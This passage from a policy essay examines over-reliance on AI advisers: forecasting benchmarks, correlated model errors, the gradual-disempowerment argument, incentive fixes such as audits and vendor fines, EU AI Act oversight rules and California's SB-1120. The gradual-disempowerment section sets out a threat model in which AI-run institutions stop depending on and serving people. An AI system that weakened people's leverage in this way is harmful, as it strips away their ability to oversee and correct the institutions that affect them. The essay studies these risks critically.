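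The other objection is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price for questions taken from prediction markets. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer on a forecasting forum, calculated that by 11 August no entrant had reliably beaten that price and 442 had done worse. A high score on these questions may therefore reflect the market price more than the AI's own judgement. But the superforecasters didn't reliably beat the price either.

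Tournaments run by Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoid the problem of old human forecasts because its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' scores against the professionals, where zero means the two groups did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
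| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a single yes-or-no question, a score of −20 could mean that the professionals gave the actual outcome a 55% chance and the bots gave it 45%. If the score were −0.26 instead, the bots would have given it 54.9%. The summer gap is small enough to be due to chance. The professionals may still have a slight edge, according to *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), because four of the ten beat every individual bot and the margin of error in spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37.

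Some forecasters now think better of AI forecasting than they did. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best LLMs couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but competition results support his view. When he wrote, bots held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup.

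### Questions about what a policy would do

Organisation A wants to know both whether a war will start and whether a particular policy would prevent one. AI's skill at the second kind of question is less certain. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought it was still behind the top superforecasters.

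Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a policymaker. Suppose the unit asks whether war is more likely if the government imposes sanctions. The right answer may be yes because governments impose sanctions when a war already looks likely, even though the sanctions themselves might make war less likely. To test whether AI can distinguish a decision's effect from the circumstances that led to it, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

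*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also leaves open whether AI's accuracy will carry over to vaguer predictions about the distant future. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 the best of them gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and that it went on to solve one.

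### Which links weaken

AI has become much more accurate at short-term forecasting, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that it becomes more convincing without becoming more accurate. Trust in these forecasts is also less likely to be misplaced, because anyone can score them within months.

Few human advisers have been tested that way. In research published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, now the institute's president, found that specialists predicted political and economic events barely better than chance, as Harford recounts. Organisation A may have trusted its own experts too much long before it bought an AI tool.

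However, trust in one kind of AI can spread to another. The systems that match superforecasters are mostly specialised products, but an analyst in a hurry may ask a general chatbot. She would then get a forecast slightly worse than an ordinary person's, according to Harford's figures. Alexander estimates that general models are only about six months behind the specialised ones, so this problem may not last long for ordinary questions.

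Greater accuracy probably strengthens some of the other links and weakens none of them. A better tool attracts more users and gives an organisation a better reason to stop paying for human forecasts. Harford compares replacing human forecasting with such a tool to having an LLM write an essay. The result may be excellent, but the person who asked for it has missed out on the thinking. He adds that a good planning exercise makes experts and decision-makers work through possible futures together, and that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. A unit that buys only the final probabilities loses these benefits, even if they are as accurate as a superforecaster's.

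### Different models, the same mistakes

If Organisation A doubts its tool's advice, it could ask a second AI from a different company. This helps only if the two tend to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Models agreed more often when they shared a developer or base architecture, and also when both were accurate. As models improve, then, their remaining mistakes seem to become more alike. This may be partly because some wrong answers are nearly right, so accurate models tend to pick the same ones.

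The effect on a second opinion can be large. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions.

| | Unrelated errors | Second model is wrong in 60% of the cases where the first is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 1% | 6% |
| They disagree | 18% | 8% |
| Share of the first model's errors that a disagreement reveals | 90% | 40% |

When the models' errors are related, there are fewer disagreements to look into. This may make the advice seem more reliable, even though most of the first model's errors now go unnoticed.

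In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether AI models make the same forecasting errors by giving three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 568 Metaculus questions with known outcomes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. Spiro concludes that the three work as a single oracle "with noise".

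The figure is much less striking than it sounds. Spiro defines an error as the model's probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The same outcome is therefore subtracted from every model's probability on a question, and that alone creates a high correlation between their errors. If half of the events happened, two people who picked their probabilities at random would have errors correlated at 0.75.

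In Spiro's data, the three models on average overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points, so an analyst who averaged their forecasts would still overestimate it by 11 points. This error may not be specific to AI. About 70% of Metaculus questions end in "no", so someone who knew nothing and always answered 50% would be 20 points too high.

The summer tournament also fits the idea of shared errors. The ten best bots nearly matched the professionals, but Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The extra bots were weaker, which must explain part of the drop. But if the bots' errors had been unrelated, many should have cancelled out.

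There is little evidence so far on whether shared AI errors spread to people. Spiro examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. People's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than he would expect if they were only learning the truth. He estimates that his test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size he measured. The test also compared forecasts from just before the launch with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old, so it is weak evidence about how people use AI now.

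### Many organisations with one adviser

Suppose ten governments face the same decision, and any adviser is wrong 10% of the time. If each government has its own independent adviser, one government gets bad advice on average, and the chance that all ten get bad advice is one in ten billion. If they all share one adviser, the average is still one, but the chance that all ten get bad advice is 10%.

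Whether simultaneous mistakes are worse than separate ones depends on how the harms combine. If ten governments each waste money on a useless computer system, the total loss is about the same whether they do it all at once or over a decade. But if all ten run down their grain reserves in the same year, none can sell to the others, and the shortage may be far worse than ten separate ones.

A shared mistake can also be harder to discover. Pilditch points out that when everyone takes the same course, nobody tries the alternative that might have worked better. But once somebody finds the mistake, the developer may be able to correct it for every user at once, which would be impossible with ten separate teams of experts. Pilditch also accepts that a shared adviser could be an advantage if it were accurate and took account of how its users' decisions fit together.

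He expects users to reduce the similarity somewhat by tailoring their questions or adjusting the models. This takes skill and time, so a technology company is more likely to do it than a local council.

### Gradual disempowerment

A broader version of the loop, known as gradual disempowerment, became a subject of debate in 2025. Its premise is that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests largely because they depend on people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and officials, and ideas spread through human minds. If AI takes over more of the work and thinking, these systems depend less on people and have weaker incentives to serve them. This could happen without any AI seeking power or anyone making an obvious mistake.

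The insurer's clinician is a small-scale example of this. An insurer that needs 100 clinicians has to care somewhat about what they are willing to sign, because they might refuse or resign. If it needs only five, it can replace anyone who objects. Patients then lose the protection they had from clinicians' ability to refuse, which no law or contract guaranteed.

The argument is that the same change weakens economic and political protections at once, so one may not make up for the failure of another. Sceptics often expect the state to redistribute money if people lose their wages, and expect voters and democratic traditions to force the state to listen if it stops. Each expectation is reasonable alone. But a government that gets little of its revenue from workers has less reason to fear them, and AI may increasingly write the news and arguments that shape what voters want.

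Many AI safety researchers instead reply that AI that reliably does what people want will be better than we are at solving the problem, and that if developers fail to build it, we will have worse things to worry about than gradual disempowerment. This reply is serious, since a patient with a capable AI of her own could contest a refusal in minutes and regain some of the power she had lost. But it matters whom the AI serves, and companies and governments will probably build the most capable systems. By then, their own incentives may already have changed because they depend less on people.

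No data cover the whole argument, so it is still conjecture. The part about taxes can be compared with oil states. Several governments that rely on oil revenue tax their citizens lightly and give them little say in government, but Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This suggests institutions can survive the change if they are strong before it begins. The comparison is rough, though, because even the richest oil state needs people to staff its ministries and army.

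## Ways to change the incentives

Many of the incentives behind over-reliance come from rules, such as a form that only people who disagree with the AI have to fill in or a fee that vendors earn only for refusals. Whoever wrote these rules can change them, but someone has to pay for each change, and the people who could order it sometimes profit from the current rules.

### Making disagreement as easy as agreement

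An employer that asks for written reasons only when staff override the AI can drop the requirement or extend it to every decision. Dropping it takes no extra work, but managers lose a useful record of where the AI goes wrong. Extending it takes a lot of time. If a clinician handles 1,000 files, overrides the software in 50 of them and needs five minutes for each explanation, her paperwork grows from about 4 hours to 83, unless she pastes the same sentence into the 950 files where she follows the software, as she probably would.

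A quicker option is to ask the decision-maker for reasons in a random tenth of files, picked after she has made her decision. This takes about eight hours, and she is equally likely to have to explain herself whether she agreed or disagreed with the AI. She can still save effort by accepting its advice without reading the file.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it harder to override a tool that helps child welfare staff decide which families to investigate. Any override required a written justification and a supervisor's approval. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) lists such rules among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. It also cites a study in which the county's staff overrode many of the tool's errors, so extra paperwork doesn't stop everyone from overriding. Child welfare workers may be unusually willing to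 do the paperwork because they know what can happen to a child they overlook.

Employers can also have staff record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Green cites experiments in which this improved how people worked with an algorithm. The record also gives the clinician some protection from blame, since she can show that she considered the case herself, like the radiologist who read the scan twice. But the employer pays for the extra reading, which may use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. Under a tight quota, staff might enter a hasty guess and then switch to the AI's answer.

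In Holstein and colleagues' experiment, bonuses for correct independent answers made people less willing to accept the AI's answer, but some collected the bonus for answers they had copied from the AI. Paying only for answers recorded before the AI's output appears would prevent this. In real work the employer often doesn't know the right answer, but it could plant files in which it knows the AI's recommendation is wrong.

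Suppose proper checking costs a clinician $10 worth of effort per file, and her employer plants errors in 20 of her 1,000 files. She can't tell which 20, so she has to check all 1,000, which costs her $10,000. If she had no other reason to check, the employer would have to pay her a bonus of at least $500 for each planted error she caught, or $10,000 in total. It could give her more time per file instead, but either way it can't get careful checking for much less than the checking costs.

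One easy change is to show decision-makers a prediction without a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess's model supports this when the judge already sees the risk score, because a "jail" recommendation then adds only the threat of blame. Green also sees promise in tools that support a decision without recommending one. But a score affects people even without a recommendation. In studies he cites, risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to weigh risk more heavily relative to other considerations in simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Removing a recommendation can also remove a benefit. Kentucky's legislature wanted more lenient bail, and its recommendation increased leniency in a way that the risk level alone had not.

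### Paying vendors for accuracy

The simplest change to a payment rule like WISeR's is to pay the vendor the same fee for every request it reviews, so that it gains nothing by refusing one. Medicare would then pay for some reviews that save it no money. The vendor would also keep more of its fee by reading less, and would have no financial reason to check its software's output more carefully if the software got worse.

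Fines could give it one, but WISeR's payment formula includes none for individual wrongful refusals. In the earlier example, a wrongful refusal that nobody contests brings the vendor $185, which is its $225 fee minus $40 for the clinician's review. Suppose auditors re-examine a random share of these refusals, recognise every wrongful one, take back the $225 and impose a fine. The vendor's average gain from a wrongful refusal is then

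$185 − audit rate × ($225 + fine).

If auditors examine 10% of refusals, a fine of $1,625 reduces the gain to zero, because a tenth of $1,850 is $185.

This removes the profit from refusals that the vendor knows to be wrong, but the vendor can still profit from refusing when it is unsure. A correct refusal still earns $185 and a wrongful one now costs nothing on average, so the vendor gains by refusing even a request that is 90% likely to be valid. For the vendor to gain only from refusals that are more likely right than wrong, a wrongful refusal has to cost it as much as a correct one earns.

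| Share of refusals audited | Fine that cancels the gain from a wrongful refusal | Fine that makes the vendor refuse only when the refusal is probably right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $18,275 | $36,775 |
| 5% | $3,475 | $7,175 |
| 10% | $1,625 | $3,475 |
| 20% | $700 | $1,625 |

The figures are for a treatment that costs Medicare $1,000. For a $5,000 treatment, the vendor's fee is $1,125. If 10% of refusals were audited and the fine were $1,625, the vendor would still make $810 on average from a wrongful refusal. The fine should therefore rise with the fee. Auditors will also miss some errors. If they recognise only half of the wrongful refusals they examine, auditing 10% has the same effect as auditing 5% perfectly.

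The audits are affordable on these assumptions. If each costs $200, auditing 100 of every 1,000 refusals costs $20,000, compared with $225,000 in fees. Setting the fine too high is the greater danger. A vendor that faces heavy fines for wrongful refusals and none for wrongful approvals will approve treatments it believes are useless, and these can also harm patients.

To avoid this, Medicare could combine a flat fee with random audits of both approvals and refusals, and fine the vendor for errors in either direction. The fines would need to be larger, because they would have to make careful reading worth its cost. Suppose careful reading costs $40 a file and cuts the error rate from 10% to 3%. The vendor then spends $4,000 to prevent seven errors in 100 files, or about $571 per error. If auditors examine one file in ten, careful reading saves the vendor money only if the fine is above about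 $5,700. Insurance that covered the fines would weaken this incentive, unless the premium rose with the vendor's errors.

There is little evidence on how AI vendors would respond to such a rule. They might demand higher fees, or dispute every fine by arguing that experts disagree about borderline cases. A buyer that profits from wrongful refusals, such as a private insurer, has no reason to commission the audits, so a regulator would probably have to require them.

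### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act imposes human oversight duties on both vendors and buyers of high-risk systems, but as of December 2026 these duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review notes that they were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. An amendment in force since 27 July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

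| High-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone system, for example for hiring or credit | From 2 December 2027 |
| System covered by EU product safety law, for example in a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| Private organisation's system already in use by the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly afterwards |
| Public authority's system already in use by then | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

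The exemption for existing systems gives private organisations a reason to buy before the deadline and keep what they bought. A company that replaces an old hiring tool with a better one in 2028 takes on legal duties it could have avoided by keeping the old one. These duties add to the other obstacles to switching, although vendors that regularly redesign their products will lose the exemption anyway.

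Article 14 mainly binds vendors. Besides the provisions on automation bias and overrides, the European Commission's text requires vendors to let overseers understand a system's limits, interpret its output and stop it safely. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each alone would miss 40% of false matches, together they miss 16% if they judge independently, but still 40% if the second simply goes along with the first. The law can waive this check in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do serious harm.

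Article 26 binds the buying organisation, so it affects the incentives more directly. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, overseers must have competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Support could include enough time to read a file, which would limit quotas. But the article also preserves the organisation's "freedom to organise its own resources", and an employer could argue that this covers caseloads. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying the article, and could settle the question there by stating that support includes time.

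Enforcing the rule on awareness will be hard. An inspector can check whether a vendor's instructions mention automation bias. But Laux and Ruschemeier point out that proving the bias affected a particular decision is difficult, because often nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been. They propose that the technical standards refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, and the postponement leaves some time for that. Before the Act was adopted, an article in The Parliament Magazine went further and called for the Act to require tests of human oversight. One way to run such a test would be to plant known errors, and an inspector could read the result without guessing what anyone was thinking.

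An experiment by researchers at the Commission shows why such tests are needed. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a biased one. The professionals rejected nearly half of the recommendations, so they weren't accepting advice automatically, but they followed the biased AI as often as the fair one, 55% of the time. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

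### A clinician's name on every refusal

Some American states regulate the insurer's decision directly. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances.

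The law makes a refusal more work than an approval. An insurer's staff can approve a request without a clinician, but a refusal requires a clinician, a written explanation of the clinical reasons, and the responsible professional's name and direct telephone number. A clinician who expects an angry doctor to call has a reason to read the file first. In the cost model, this raises *f*, her share of the loss when she follows bad advice, while an approval adds no burden. Insurers pay for the extra hours and presumably pass some of the cost on in premiums.

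State officials can inspect the software, and they review each insurer's compliance during periodic visits. They may also fine an insurer each time it fails to meet a requirement. These powers are more useful than only requiring human review, because they apply to the company that chose the software and the staffing.

However, the bill sets deadlines for the insurer's decisions but no minimum reading time or maximum caseload for the clinician. A clinician with 100 recommended refusals to review in an eight-hour day would have less than five minutes for each, including the explanation. She could open every record, sign every refusal and appear to comply. An inspector would have to look at her workload, or ask another clinician to decide some of the files again, to find out whether she had really considered them.

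### Reviewers who take the blame

A clinician in that position might do little for patients and still take the blame when a refusal turns out to be wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

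Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They thought there was too much water, because the control room had no direct indicator of the coolant level and they had to infer the level from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also ignored problems with the filters that clogged that night. Early news reports nevertheless blamed human error. She makes a similar point about the Uber crash, after which the safety driver faced possible criminal charges.

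Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, others stress that people keep their discretion, and the most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight. He argues that all three fail because people are generally bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that the policies do harm by making a poor tool look safe and moving responsibility from the leaders who chose it to the staff who use it.

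In Detroit, for example, police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who called the investigation sloppy and noted that the detective and his commander had been disciplined. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked the match, but they were not the ones who decided to use such a system in a largely Black city when it was known to be less accurate on Black faces.

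Courts can fall into the same habit. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use the risk tool COMPAS at sentencing provided they kept their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court said it would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green replies that a tool has a purpose only if it is allowed to change decisions, and that if it does change them, it needs to be accurate no matter how much discretion the judge has.

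The shift in blame also weakens the organisation's incentive to improve its software. Suppose each wrongful refusal costs an insurer an average of $1,000 in damages and lost customers. Software that prevents 100 wrongful refusals is then worth $100,000 to the insurer. If a named clinician takes some of the blame and the insurer's cost falls to $600 per refusal, the same software is worth only $60,000.

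These are good reasons not to treat a reviewer as sufficient protection, but weaker reasons to remove her. MiDAS falsely accused thousands of people when it ran without reviewers, while Allegheny County's reviewers caught errors. A reviewer can also make refusals slower and more expensive, which matters when the organisation profits from them. Green himself opposes letting algorithms decide alone and accepts that better design could improve oversight by an unknown amount.

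Holding a reviewer partly responsible gives her a reason to check the AI's advice if she has the time, information and authority to change the result. If she doesn't, more responsibility only makes her job worse. The law could keep her in the process and leave the employer liable for errors she had no realistic chance to catch. Juries may also need to know the AI's error rate, since telling mock jurors the rate made them less harsh on a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI.

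Green's own proposal concerns the people who choose the tool. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the document, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. This would have been a serious obstacle for Robodebt, because outsiders could spot its flaw from a description. The process would take staff time, and people who would benefit from a good tool would wait longer for it. An agency that had already promised savings would also have a reason to write a flattering report, so someone independent should do the testing. Software that changes every few months would need more than one approval.

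### Keeping a way back

An organisation could check whether an AI tool is still worth using by regularly deciding some cases without it. Suppose an insurer handles 10,000 requests a month and picks 200 at random for clinicians to decide without the software. If each of these takes half an hour longer, that adds 100 hours of work a month, less than one full-time job. Independent reviewers then judge these decisions and a sample of those made with the software. The insurer would learn very little from a single month, but after a year it would know its clinicians' unaided error rate to within about one percentage point.

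If the software is better, patients in the comparison group will get more wrong decisions, about six extra a month if the error rate is 8% without the software and 5% with it. Clinicians who are out of practice could also make the software look better than it is, so the insurer should keep a sample of decisions from before it bought the software. The Japanese colonoscopy centre with AI in only half of its rooms had a comparison of this kind, and its doctors stayed in practice.

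In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots practice flying by hand when conditions were suitable, because it was concerned that constant use of automation could weaken their ability to recover from trouble. The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board, shows this danger. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft. Elish notes that observers found the crash especially tragic because the fatal error would have been easy to fix. She also warns against blaming only the pilots, since the design of the automation shaped what they could do.

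Practicing without AI takes time and may mean slightly worse results on those days. It also prepares people better for an AI that stops working than for one that gives wrong advice with no sign of a problem, like the AI in Morey and colleagues' experiment with nurses.

Contracts can reduce the cost of leaving. In the earlier example of lock-in, going back to human reviewers cost an insurer $3 million and saved it $1 million a year. If the contract required the vendor to pay $2 million of that cost when errors exceeded an agreed level, the insurer would recover the remaining $1 million within a year. The vendor would charge for this risk, and if it expected one contract in five to end this way, it would need to add about $400,000 to the price of each. It would also have a strong reason to dispute the error rate, so the contract should specify who measures it and how.

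The contract should also give the buyer the records it needs to judge the tool. The AI Act will require organisations to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is too short when a missed cancer may take years to appear. Organisations will also have to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. That would be very hard for a hospital that can't work without its software.

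An expiry date forces a decision that managers could otherwise put off. WISeR is due to end in December 2031 unless CMS extends it, so its supporters will have to argue for keeping it. But six years is long enough for doctors and contractors to reorganise their work around it. An expiry date helps most when the organisation has comparison cases and enough staff to work without the tool. Otherwise managers will probably renew it because they have no alternative ready.

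### Pilditch's programme

Pilditch proposes awareness, investigation and intervention to deal with the trap he describes. Awareness means that developers, users and governments should know where AI reasons poorly. He hopes this will reduce misplaced trust, slow careless adoption and gradually make accuracy a goal of the whole system. But he warns that publicising the use of AI without good practice and a commitment to accuracy could speed up misuse, presumably because people would see that everyone else was using it.

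Researchers would compare AI with people on many kinds of uncertain problems. They would write a large set of test problems and have people grade the reasoning as well as the answers. He thinks old forecasting questions are not enough because the hardest policy problems are too rare and too different from one another. He also hopes that modelling the feedback loops will help governments find where a small change would have a large effect.

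Proposed interventions include better AI tools and better policy. AI tools could look for plans that do reasonably well in many possible futures instead of predicting the single most likely one. A government unsure how bad a drought will be might prefer a water plan that copes with most droughts to one that is ideal for the forecast. The plan could also include warning signs that show when the government should revise it. The policy proposals would have people who use AI for critical decisions document which system they used, why they chose it and what its limits are. Error-prone outputs would carry warnings, and overseers would come from varied backgrounds so that one group's interests don't dominate.

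The documentation rule changes an incentive because it adds work to using AI rather than to disagreeing with it. Warnings could also lead developers to make their products more accurate if buyers avoided those with warnings. Pilditch thinks the same feedback loops could become useful, since an accurate tool would spread through imitation just as a poor one does.

Most of the programme, though, aims to change what people know. It leaves payment, liability, caseloads and the cost of leaving a contract largely as they are, although his own list of organisational incentives includes cost, speed and a preference for near-term results. A minister who has already counted the savings from a bad system would still lose them by stopping it. A case manager at naviHealth could have read a warning on every projection, documented the algorithm's limits and still faced dismissal for missing the 1% target.
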